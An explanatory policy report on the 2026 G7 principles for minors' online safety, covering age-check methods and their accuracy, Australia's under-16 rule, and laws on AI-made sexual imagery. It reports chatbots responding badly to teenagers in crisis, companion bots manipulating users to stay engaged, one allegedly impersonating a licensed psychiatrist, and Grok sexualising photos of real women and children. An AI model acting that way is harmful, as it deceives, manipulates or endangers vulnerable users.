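| Protective settings for privacy, safety and addiction | Asks for them by default, and says feeds should not maximise engagement | Met, with a specific demand on feeds |
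| Age checks that exclude self-declaration | Asks for "robust" and "reliable" checks | Exclusion missing |
| Easy-to-use parental controls | Asks for them in similar words | Met |
| Prevention of problematic use, and awareness-raising | Asks for education and campaigns | Met |
| Closer scientific cooperation | Promises to define common research priorities | Partly met |
| Get states and companies to take the necessary measures | "Calls on" companies; governments promise to cooperate with a view to applying measures | Met only in a weak sense |
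| Cover emerging risks, such as those from generative AI | Names chatbots and deepfakes | Met |

The kit says the text should *engager* states and companies, which can mean either to commit them or to urge them. The ministers only urged them, so whether the text does what the kit describes depends on how one reads the verb. French officials may have thought that "robust" and "reliable" already rule out self-declaration, or they may have written that part of the kit before losing the point. France issued the kit on the day of the meeting, so it may understate what France had asked for in February or March.

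France was also blunter than its partners about the cause of the problem. In the kit it blames the platforms' business models, which depend on capturing attention and exploit "cognitive biases". On the morning of the meeting, Swissinfo's *Francia anticipa avances en el G7 en la protección de los menores* quoted Le Hénanff on "systemic" risks caused by platforms and their models. In the principles, the ministers refer only to "certain digital services" with features that maximise attention. Whoever asked for it, this wording is softer than France's, because a company can remove a feature much more easily than it can change how it makes money.

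### Who asked for the passages on free expression and parental consent?

In the first principle, the ministers call free expression and privacy "fundamental to free societies" and treat both as part of keeping minors safe. They give this as their reason for wanting age checks to allow for parental consent. They also tie the seven principles to existing law five times, in the passages on age checks, sexual abuse material, parental controls and risk assessment.

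No published source shows who proposed any of this wording. It sounds American, and the request for the "least invasive means" resembles the "least restrictive means" of strict scrutiny in US constitutional law, but Europeans also had reasons to want it. EU data protection law limits the collection of personal data and requires parental consent for some uses of children's data. According to the POLITICO report cited in LB.ua's *США і Британія сперечаються із Францією щодо посилення безпеки дітей в інтернеті* (2026), even the French bill would have barred under-15s from social media only if they lacked parental consent.

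The emphasis on parents raises a similar question, since six of the seven principles mention them. In *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation criticised the same emphasis in the G7 leaders' June text. It saw the "fingerprints" of an industry that would rather not redesign its products in the text's focus on parental controls and digital literacy. The White House favoured parental controls, but so did France, which had put them on its own list.

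### How much did France give up?

No earlier draft of the principles appears to be public, so nobody outside the talks can say exactly what changed. The adopted text does have traces of late editing. In the sixth principle, minors' safety "is ensured safeguarded", and in the fifth, companies use data to "influence shape" what users experience. In both places, someone seems to have added a replacement verb without deleting the original. "Ensured" is a stronger commitment than "safeguarded", so the edit to the sixth principle may be a small part of the watering down that the French official described, but it could equally be a matter of style.

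On the evidence available, the dilution of France's commitments looks moderate. France lost the explicit exclusion of self-declaration, and the ministers left out its criticism of business models. It also failed to secure a binding commitment for governments to act, though it may never have expected one. But the ministers kept the demand that feeds should not maximise minors' engagement, which would have been an obvious target if the United States and Britain had set out to remove everything uncomfortable for the platforms.

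An exclusion limited to pornography sites might have been acceptable to everyone. The US Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law that requires these sites to ask for more than a typed date of birth, and British law has the same requirement. It is not known whether anyone in Paris suggested this limit.

France could instead have published a stronger text alone. It had done something similar nine days earlier, after G7 education ministers discussed the same subject, when it issued *A Safer Digital Space for Minors* (2026) as a "Communiqué of the French Presidency". Such a text could have kept the ban on self-declaration, but Le Hénanff could not then have told the platforms that Washington and London supported it.

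## Which age checks would meet the first principle?

France wanted a ban on self-declaration, which would have removed only the weakest of five common ways to check age. None of the other four fully meets the first G7 principle, which asks for checks that are robust, reliable, privacy-preserving and interoperable, and that use the least invasive means. For adults, a signed "over 18" proof that hides the user's identity comes closest. A limit of 15 or 16 is harder to check, because many teenagers have no identity document and software cannot estimate their age precisely from their faces.

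### How each method works

**Self-declaration** means the user types in a date of birth. It collects very little data and excludes nobody, but a child can get past it by typing a different year. It was still common in 2024, when Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned eight services, including YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Many of them relied on it alone to check new users' ages, according to the regulator's statement, carried by Medianet (2025).

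**Inference from behaviour.** The service uses information it already has, such as how long an email address has existed, which accounts the user follows and whether friends have posted birthday messages. A model trained on users of known age estimates an age range from these signals. If the range doesn't fit the stated date of birth, the service can restrict the account or ask for better evidence. The method requires the service to monitor what users do, even though they don't notice the check. It also fails on new accounts, which have no history.

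**Facial age estimation.** The user takes a selfie, and the software usually checks that a live person is in front of the camera. A model trained on faces of known age then estimates the user's age, say 17.2 years, compares it with a pass mark and returns a yes or no. The system should then delete the image. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) found that some products do all of this on the user's phone, so the image never leaves it. Unlike face recognition, the method doesn't need to identify the user.

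In a **document check**, the user photographs a passport or identity card, or holds it against the phone so an app can read the chip. Software looks for signs of forgery and reads the date of birth. It then compares the photo on the document with a new selfie, to stop a child from using a parent's passport. This gives an exact age, but whoever runs the check also learns the user's name and sees their face.

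**Tokens.** These separate the document check from the website:

1. The user proves their age once to an issuer, such as a bank or a government identity service.
2. The issuer sends the user's phone a digitally signed statement, "over 18", with no name or date of birth.
3. A website asks for proof of age and the phone presents the statement.
4. The website checks the signature, which shows that the statement is genuine, and lets the user in.

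If the phone presented the same statement to every website, the operators could compare records and track the user across their sites. An issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use statements. A more advanced solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves the phone holds a valid statement without revealing the statement.

France calls its version double anonymity, because the website doesn't learn who the user is and the issuer doesn't learn which website the user is visiting. Since 2025 the French media regulator, Arcom, has required the pornography sites under its rules to offer at least one such method. The European Commission published a design for an age-verification app in July 2025 and began testing it with Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain. The first version lets users prove that they are over 18, and countries can adapt it to other ages.

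### How accurate is facial age estimation?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest independent test. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST runs developers' software on about 11 million archived photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests, and compares each estimate with the person's recorded age. The test does not cover disguises, make-up or attempts to fool the camera. The results therefore show how well the software estimates age when people aren't trying to deceive it, which is easier than catching a 13-year-old who is trying to look 17.

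NIST last updated its results on 6 November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, software from the company Innovatrics was the most accurate for ages 13 to 17, with an average error of 1.45 years. Idemia's average error was 1.47 years. These figures come from Mexican visa photos, which are more uniform than selfies taken at home.

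After the August 2026 round, Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* found that software tends to overestimate younger people's ages, so it lets in more children under the limit and inconveniences fewer teenagers over it. It also treats groups differently. With a pass mark of 25, the tested programs on average accepted 70% of 24-year-old men from East Africa but only 51% of women of the same age from Eastern Europe. The women would have to show a document more often, which is hard to reconcile with the principle's request for "fair" checks.

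Providers can reduce these errors by setting the pass mark well above the legal age. The British company Yoti tested its own software on selfies of 14- to 17-year-olds for a service with a minimum age of 18. When it raised the pass mark from 21 to 25, the share who got through fell from 1.10% to 0.04%. This works for pornography sites, because few 15-year-olds look 25 and most adults who look younger than that can show an identity document.

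### What did the Australian trial find?

Australia tested age-check technology before its minimum age for social media took effect. The government commissioned the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification company, to assess products from 48 providers, partly with school pupils. The company's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025) concluded that age assurance can work "privately, efficiently and effectively". That conclusion applies to the technology in general. The trial did not set out to certify each product and found no single method that suited every use.

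The results for face estimation at a limit of 16 are much less encouraging than the headline:

| True age | Wrongly accepted as 16 or over | Wrongly rejected as under 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | – |
| 13 | 38% | – |
| 14 | 59% | – |
| 15 | 73% | – |
| 16 | – | 14% |
| 17 | – | 9% |

These are averages for six providers. The testers left out two others because they did consistently badly at this limit, so the average for all eight would have been worse. The figure for 15-year-olds is based on only 374 tests. The report's text gives lower rejection rates (8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds) than its table, and does not explain the difference.

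John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over its preliminary report and press release. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* says the evidence contradicted some of the trial's favourable claims about the technology. Before the final report came out, Biometric Update's *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial with hyperbole* had argued that the trial only had to show that one participant's product could be deployed. That is a fair reading of the trial's narrow question, but a government choosing an age limit also needs to know how many children would get past the checks.

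Some of the criticism goes too far. The Free Speech Union's Australian branch objected that the trial recommended a system that would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. The trial recommended no system, and the figure seems to come from the results for a different age limit, where 45% of 10-year-olds passed as 13 or over. The group also said that the technology failed on Indigenous Australians. The trial found no significant evidence of that, but by its own account its samples were too small to settle the question.

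### A worked example at a limit of 16

Suppose a social network with a minimum age of 16 checks age by face estimation alone, and 10,000 fifteen-year-olds and 10,000 seventeen-year-olds try to join. At the error rates in the Australian trial, the network would admit 7,326 of the fifteen-year-olds and reject 866 of the seventeen-year-olds.

A network with more accurate software would do better. If its errors average 1.45 years, as in the NIST results, and follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 1.8 years (1.45 × √(π/2)). The sum is simpler if every fifteen-year-old counts as exactly 15.5 and every seventeen-year-old as exactly 17.5. A fifteen-year-old then passes if the software guesses at least half a year too high, which happens 39% of the time. A seventeen-year-old fails if it guesses more than a year and a half too low, which happens 20% of the time.

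The network can add a buffer by accepting only people whose estimated age is 18 or 19 and sending everyone else to a document check. In this example, the document check stops 95% of the fifteen-year-olds and clears 90% of the seventeen-year-olds. The other 10% of seventeen-year-olds lack a document or give up. The 95% and 90% rates are illustrative assumptions.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 15-year-olds accepted by face alone | 17-year-olds sent to the document check | 15-year-olds who get in overall | 17-year-olds shut out overall |
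|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,920 | 2,050 | 4,220 | 200 |
| 18 | 840 | 6,080 | 1,300 | 610 |
| 19 | 270 | 7,950 | 760 | 800 |

Raising the pass mark from 16 to 19 keeps out more than four-fifths of the fifteen-year-olds who would otherwise get in. But about 17,700 of the 20,000 teenagers would then have to show a document. For this age group, the face scan would do little more than delay the document check. A 35-year-old would still pass on the scan alone, so buffers look better when a provider reports results for all its users together.

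The example also leaves out the software's apparent tendency to guess too high. In the Australian results, the error rates for 15- and 17-year-olds fit a bell curve centred about 2.2 years above the true age, with a standard deviation of 2.7 years. With errors like that, about 3,100 of the fifteen-year-olds would pass the face check even at a pass mark of 19, the minimum that the Age Check Certification Scheme suggests for reliable results.

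### What happened when Australia made checks compulsory?

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. Platforms can choose their methods, though eSafety has told them that self-declaration is not enough on its own. Children and parents face no penalties.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, and more than 310,000 others by early March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). These figures don't show how many children left, because one child may have several accounts, including some they no longer use.

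Surveys give a better idea. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on at least one of ten restricted platforms fell from 52.4% just before the rule to 42.1% three months after it began, a drop of about a fifth. The share using the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, or about a twentieth. The follow-up covered 803 children, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*.

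An earlier survey of 898 parents found a larger drop in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%. Parents may have overestimated the change. In the later study, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which also suggests that the rule made some children's use less visible at home.

Half of the children who kept their accounts (50.2%) said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Some said that they had given their age as 16 or over (37.1%) or that the platform had wrongly judged them old enough (18.2%). Fewer had used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or had a parent's help. The Australian results are therefore better evidence of platforms not checking than of how well a strict check would work.

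Some platforms that did check ages let under-16s repeat the same test until it put them at 16 or over. In the worked example, a fifteen-year-old has a 39% chance of passing once, which would rise to 77% within three attempts if each attempt were independent. Real attempts are not independent, since the face stays the same, but changes in lighting, angle or make-up can alter the estimate. Some platforms also invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age test. Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* adds the regulator's concern that some platforms relied too heavily on the age people stated when they signed up.

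A commercial survey published in June points to the same conclusion. According to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), the data company Pureprofile found that only 31% of children had ever had their face scanned for an age check. Nearly half of those children said they had passed as over 16.

Children also moved to other services, using messaging apps and online games more often. The share using Pinterest, which was not among the ten restricted platforms, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities, though three months is a short time for such changes to appear.

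In March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government has since said it will raise penalties. Given's *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban* reports that the trade association for age-check companies wants compulsory independent audits of every restricted platform. The association argues that social media companies may prefer to pay fines and see the law fail. Its members would profit from stricter enforcement, but an audit would be a good way to find out whether the tools are weak or the platforms are using them badly.

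### Britain's checks on pornography

Britain has had a stricter rule since 25 July 2025. Services that carry pornography must use "highly effective" age checks, such as face estimation, documents, credit cards or digital identity services. Within days, VPN apps rose to the top of the British download charts. According to the regulator Ofcom, daily VPN use more than doubled that summer, then partly fell back.

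The figures do not show how many of the new VPN users were children. A 15-year-old may use a VPN to avoid the check, but so may a 40-year-old who doesn't want to show a passport to a pornography site. Visits to the largest sites also fell sharply, but viewing may have fallen less, because a British visitor with a VPN appears in the statistics as a visitor from another country. Other people may have moved to sites that ignore the law.

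VPNs seem to have mattered less in Australia mainly because few children needed them. If platforms there start checking everyone, more children will probably try VPNs. A social network can respond better than a pornography site can, because it has a record of each account's history. If a user's friends, school and usual log-ins are all in Melbourne, a sudden log-in from Norway is probably through a VPN.

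### Privacy, free expression and the replies

The main privacy objection is that age checks create records that someone can steal or misuse. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked one of its contractors and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some users had sent those documents to appeal against decisions about their age. The Australian trial also found that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, these providers had no specific guidance and seemed to be overestimating what regulators would eventually need, which could lead them to collect data unnecessarily.

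Supporters reply that a well-designed check leaves little data to steal. A phone can estimate a user's age from an image without sending it anywhere, and a token can prove age without revealing a name. These descriptions of the technology are accurate, but users usually cannot see whether a company has deleted their data, so they depend on someone else to inspect the system.

Critics object on free-expression grounds that people may avoid lawful material if they have to identify themselves first. Supporters compare the check to showing identification to buy alcohol in a shop. A shop assistant looks at the card and gives it back, so the comparison fits a token better than a website that keeps a copy of a user's passport with a record of what they watched.

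Teenagers have an interest in free expression too. If a check for a minimum age of 16 wrongly rejects a 17-year-old, it can cut them off from friends, news and political discussion. Those without documents have the most trouble correcting the mistake. Providers can offer an appeal or another way to prove age, such as confirmation by a school or doctor. They can also check age only where the risk is higher, for instance before a user can receive messages from strangers. That fits the word "risk-based" in the principle better than checking everyone who opens the app.

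### Which criteria conflict?

| Method | Robustness | Privacy | Reuse on other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Very weak | Very good | Easy, but of no value |
| Inference | Unclear; weak on new accounts | Poor, since it relies on monitoring | Difficult without sharing personal data |
| Face estimation | Good well away from the age limit, weak near it | Good if the image stays on the phone | Limited, because the result is only an estimate |
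| Document check | Strong if it includes a face match | Poor if the website runs it | Possible through a token |
| Anonymous token | Strong, unless someone lends it | Very good | Very good if services accept a common standard |

The conflict between robustness and the "least invasive means" is the hardest to avoid. In the worked example, raising the pass mark from 16 to 19 cut the number of fifteen-year-olds who got in from 4,220 to 760, but raised the share of teenagers who had to show a document from about four in ten to nearly nine in ten. A government can accept more errors or more document checks. Better software will reduce both, but the principle does not give priority to either.

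Anonymity can also make cheating harder to detect. If nobody can link one token to another, nobody can easily tell that an entire class is using tokens from one older brother's phone. An issuer can limit the number of tokens per phone or require a fingerprint each time, though the fingerprint requirement does not stop a brother who is willing to provide his.

Interoperability has a similar drawback. A single proof of age that works on every service spares people from showing their passport repeatedly. But if proving age is that easy, more services may ask for it, including some with no good reason to. The issuer or app maker also becomes hard to avoid, and people without a recent smartphone or a recognised document could be shut out of many services at once.

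The ministers want checks to allow for parental consent "when needed", but verifying consent requires more information than any of these methods normally collects. The service must establish that the person giving consent is an adult and is responsible for that particular child. An "over 18" token proves only the first. Proving the second usually means identifying both people and finding a record that connects them, so a service that verifies consent properly may collect more information about a family than one that only checks the child's age.

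## How does the text deal with chatbots and AI-made sexual images?

The ministers are firmer about AI-made sexual images than about chatbots. In Principle 3, they call for action against the images, within the limits of existing law. They name chatbots as a source of risk to minors, but none of the seven principles includes a request specific to chatbots. In both areas, the duties that carry penalties come from national, state or EU law.

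### What the ministers wrote

The Declaration and the principles for minors share a paragraph on generative AI. The G7 ministers write that chatbots have benefits but "can replicate or exacerbate existing risks for minors". They are particularly concerned about AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and about deceptive, violent or coercive content, including "manipulative simulated interactions".

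The declaration doesn't define that phrase. It clearly fits a chatbot that plays a teenager's girlfriend and pleads with the user not to log off, but less clearly fits one that is just agreeable and available all night. The only remedy in the paragraph is teaching minors to recognise synthetic content and think critically about it. That helps against deception, but a 14-year-old can know that a companion is software and still become attached to it.

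The general principles would cover chatbots too, if a chatbot counts as a "digital service". A company following Principle 6 would then assess the risk that its chatbot responds badly to a suicidal child, and would point the child to help. Principle 2 would require protection from habit-forming features, but its sentence against maximising engagement is about recommendation systems, whereas a companion chatbot keeps users engaged through the conversation itself.

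The limit to existing law matters more for AI-made images than for photographs. CSAM that shows real children is illegal across the G7, but the law on wholly synthetic images is less uniform. Japan's child pornography law protects real children. In the US, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show minors in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), so prosecutors often have to rely on obscenity law. AI-made abuse imagery is also not illegal in every EU country, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The ministers did not ask any member to close these gaps.

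Principle 5 adds that users should be able to "seamlessly identify synthetic content". A label can stop a fake news clip from misleading people, but it does little for a girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her, because the image humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. The G7 ministers acknowledge in the Declaration, though not in the principles, that such images may disproportionately affect girls and young women.

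### How many minors use chatbots, and for what?

Most teenagers in the countries with good surveys use chatbots. The Pew Research Center found in autumn 2025 that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used them, and about three in ten used them daily. Internet Matters, a British online safety charity, found the same share that year among children aged 9 to 17. About a third of the British users said talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend.

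Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers about AI companions in 2025. It found that 72% had tried one and 52% used one regularly. About a third had used them for social interaction or relationships, and a similar share had chosen to discuss something serious with a companion instead of a person. The 72% figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's lower figure for use of any chatbot, so respondents probably understood the two surveys' questions differently. The answers about what teenagers do with companions are more useful than the 72% figure.

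### How do chatbots respond to a child in distress?

Some chatbots respond to teenagers' emergencies far better than others. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster and colleagues (2025) posed as teenagers in 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, simulating emergencies that involved suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. General assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time, and companion chatbots 22%.

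General assistants can still give harmful answers when a user persists. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ChatGPT 60 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 20 times each. It judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. Its researchers chose the prompts to find weaknesses, so the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager would get such a response.

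Both tests used products from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models behind them. The gap between companions and assistants is probably the more durable finding, since a companion would have to break character to recommend a helpline. The ministers did not distinguish between companions and assistants.

### The lawsuits over deaths of minors

The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, an app for creating and talking to fictional characters. His mother alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters, and that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed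 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

The case did not reach trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) describes five cases as settled, but F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that the agreements were neither final nor paid by October. It also notes that the families' claims are allegations and that no court has established what caused the deaths.

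State governments have sued as well. Kentucky's attorney general alleged in January that the chatbots had "preyed on children and led them into self-harm", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, only partly because of the lawsuits. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational pressures, but it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff, according to court papers cited in Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It wants to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the claims against it together, which could leave the families waiting for payment alongside other creditors. The bankruptcy does not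 automatically end their claims against Google.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), Character.AI reported a winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of under-18s. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended conversations, which is much stricter than anything in the G7 text.

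The legal risk extends beyond companion apps. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

### How much AI-made abuse material is there?

Nobody knows the total number of AI-made abuse images. The most widely cited counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Its analysts assess material that they find or the public reports, and decide whether it is illegal under British law and whether AI produced it. The main count covers only realistic images. The IWF counts cartoon-like images separately, and recorded 81 AI-made ones in 2025.

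| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-made still images | About 7,030 (implied) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Realistic AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not given |
| Reports to the IWF containing such material | 193 | 491 | Not given |
| Children's reports of faked sexual images of themselves | Not given | 397 | 420 |

The video figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), and the counts of reports from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the number of still images for 2026.

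The 2024 figure for still images is calculated from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which put the 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos at 14% above the previous year's. That implies about 7,040 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. The number of stills must then have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. The IWF was therefore comparing with a low year when it warned in October 2026 that six months had produced more images than all of 2025. Even so, 6,310 images in half a year is a faster rate than in 2024 or 2025.

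The image counts fluctuate partly because one offender can produce many images of the same child. The number of reports is less affected by this, and it more than doubled in 2025. AI-made images were still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded that year, but the true share may be higher because some now look like ordinary amateur photographs. Analysts often recognise these only because they know the victim from earlier material.

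Girls appear in 97% of the AI-made sexual images from 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation also found such images on chatbot services that encourage users to act out abuse, so the ministers' concerns about chatbots and AI-made sexual images overlap in some products.

The children's reports come through Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken offline. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that these reports include images altered with ordinary editing software and are based on what the child believed had happened.

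### The Grok scandal

In January 2026 it emerged that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, would sexualise photographs of real women and children when users asked. After an outcry, X said it would stop Grok from editing images of people in revealing clothes. It also promised to block users from generating similar images of real people in countries where that is illegal. Ofcom welcomed the limits but continued its investigation, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026).

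Euronews (2026) reported "millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images of women and children", which seems to overstate the scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated, from a sample of 20,000 images, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition included people in swimwear or underwear, and the Center could not tell who had consented. Many of those images would not be explicit or illegal, but the number showing children is alarming on any definition.

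Grok had a large mainstream audience, whereas users mostly had to seek out earlier "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. On 7 May, three weeks before the Paris meeting, EU lawmakers agreed to ban such systems. The G7 ministers mentioned neither Grok nor nudification apps.

### Which binding rules exist?

| Law | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Nobody may knowingly publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Prison for publishers; $53,088 per violation for platforms |
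| EU nudification ban | Companies may not sell or provide AI systems made for producing NCII or CSAM, or systems that lack adequate safeguards against it | Up to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover |
| British criminal law | Nobody may make or possess AI-made CSAM, or AI models designed to produce it | Up to five years in prison for the offence on models |
| Californian and New York chatbot laws | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Lawsuits by users in California; state fines in New York |

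The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. Its criminal ban applied at once, and the duties on platforms followed a year later. Those duties cover websites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Platforms must also remove known identical copies, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces the rule. But a platform's duty begins with a request, by which time many people may have seen the image. The Act also punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making it. The G7 ministers go further in principle by calling for "concrete preventative action" and support for victims, but they leave each country to decide what that means.

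**The EU ban** has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from putting systems on the market that are intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, such as filters and ways to detect abuse.

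A general chatbot like Grok would be judged under the second test. After January, its developer could hardly argue that such images were unforeseeable. The developer would have to show that its safeguards matched the state of the art and clearly reduced the risk, and that it fixed reported workarounds. For non-consensual intimate images, the ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent.

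On the first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop nudification apps from spreading and prevent users, including minors, from downloading them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These companies help people find the apps. App stores and search engines are easier to reach than an anonymous developer abroad, so questioning them may prove more useful than fines.

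The main doubt is whether the EU ban can be enforced. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports a warning that many national authorities may lack the legal powers they need. It also quotes Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, who argues that requiring victims to be identifiable makes protection harder to obtain. That objection is weaker for children, because the EU applies this condition to NCII but not to CSAM. In Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the law professor Philipp Hacker expects the ban to make such content harder to produce and to push large companies towards better safeguards, which seems realistic.

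The ban does not cover every user, because the EU's AI Act generally excludes personal, non-professional use from its duties on users. If a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate, national criminal law would normally apply instead.

**Britain** already treats realistic AI-made CSAM like photographs, and cartoon-like versions are illegal too. A newer offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce CSAM, so police can act before they find any images. After the Grok scandal, the government also brought into force an offence of creating, or asking someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. The Internet Watch Foundation wants British law to go further, because it still doesn't require AI companies to test before release whether their models can produce abuse images. The G7 ministers did not ask for such tests either.

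**Chatbot laws** are newer and mostly American. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California requires a similar reminder for minors that also suggests taking a break, and operators must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms.

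Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same rules require labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-made content, so they give Principle 5 legal force in the three G7 countries in the EU.

On chatbots, the G7 declaration adds a shared acknowledgement of the risk, which the leaders took up at Évian in a paragraph on conversational AI. The declaration does not call for a crisis procedure, although New York and California both required one by the time the ministers met in Paris. The principle on age assurance may be more useful in practice, because California's extra protections apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages can avoid many of them.

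## Have leaders and governments acted on the principles for minors?

The G7 leaders endorsed the principles at Évian on 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the ministers adopted them, and asked for more on chatbots. Since the ministers met in May, Britain has announced a ban on social media for under-16s, France has tried and failed to ban it for under-15s, and the European Commission has proposed a law for the whole EU. But all three efforts began before that meeting, and none of the age limits was in force by early December.

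### What changed between Paris and Évian

The leaders' drafters clearly worked from the ministers' text, because they copied its mistaken wording that minors' safety "is ensured safeguarded". But they also rewrote several of the requests.

| Subject | Ministers, 29 May | Leaders, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | "Robust" and "reliable", by the "least invasive means" | "Effective and innovative", while preserving privacy |
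| Video and news feeds | Favour suitable content; do not maximise engagement | Favour suitable content |
| Chatbots | Named as a risk, with no specific request | Default safety settings, parental controls and age assurance |
| Sexual abuse material | "Must be prevented", without saying by whom | Providers "must implement" detection and removal |
| Follow-up | No deadline | Ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026 |

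The paragraph on conversational AI is the main addition. On a companion app, a 14-year-old's account would start with protective settings on, a parent would have tools to manage it, and the company would have some way of knowing the user is 14. The G7 leaders worded this request more softly than most of the others. They "call on" providers to develop age checks for digital services in general, but for chatbots they write only that it is "important" for providers to act "in a timely manner". Like the ministers, they did not ask for a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

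The leaders were firmer on sexual abuse material and told providers to find and remove it. They did not say whether this covers encrypted messages, which the company carrying them cannot read. They also called the prohibition of such material, and of grooming and sexual extortion, a "non-negotiable principle" in developing AI, and asked companies to work with the police against extremists and drug traffickers who recruit minors online.

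Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the call. All except Egypt had been guests at the ministers' meeting in Paris, as had Switzerland, which is not on the leaders' list. Companies have now received the same requests from the governments of many more of their users. India alone has more children than all the G7 countries together. The wider support does not make the text more binding.

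### Did disagreement over regulation hold the leaders back?

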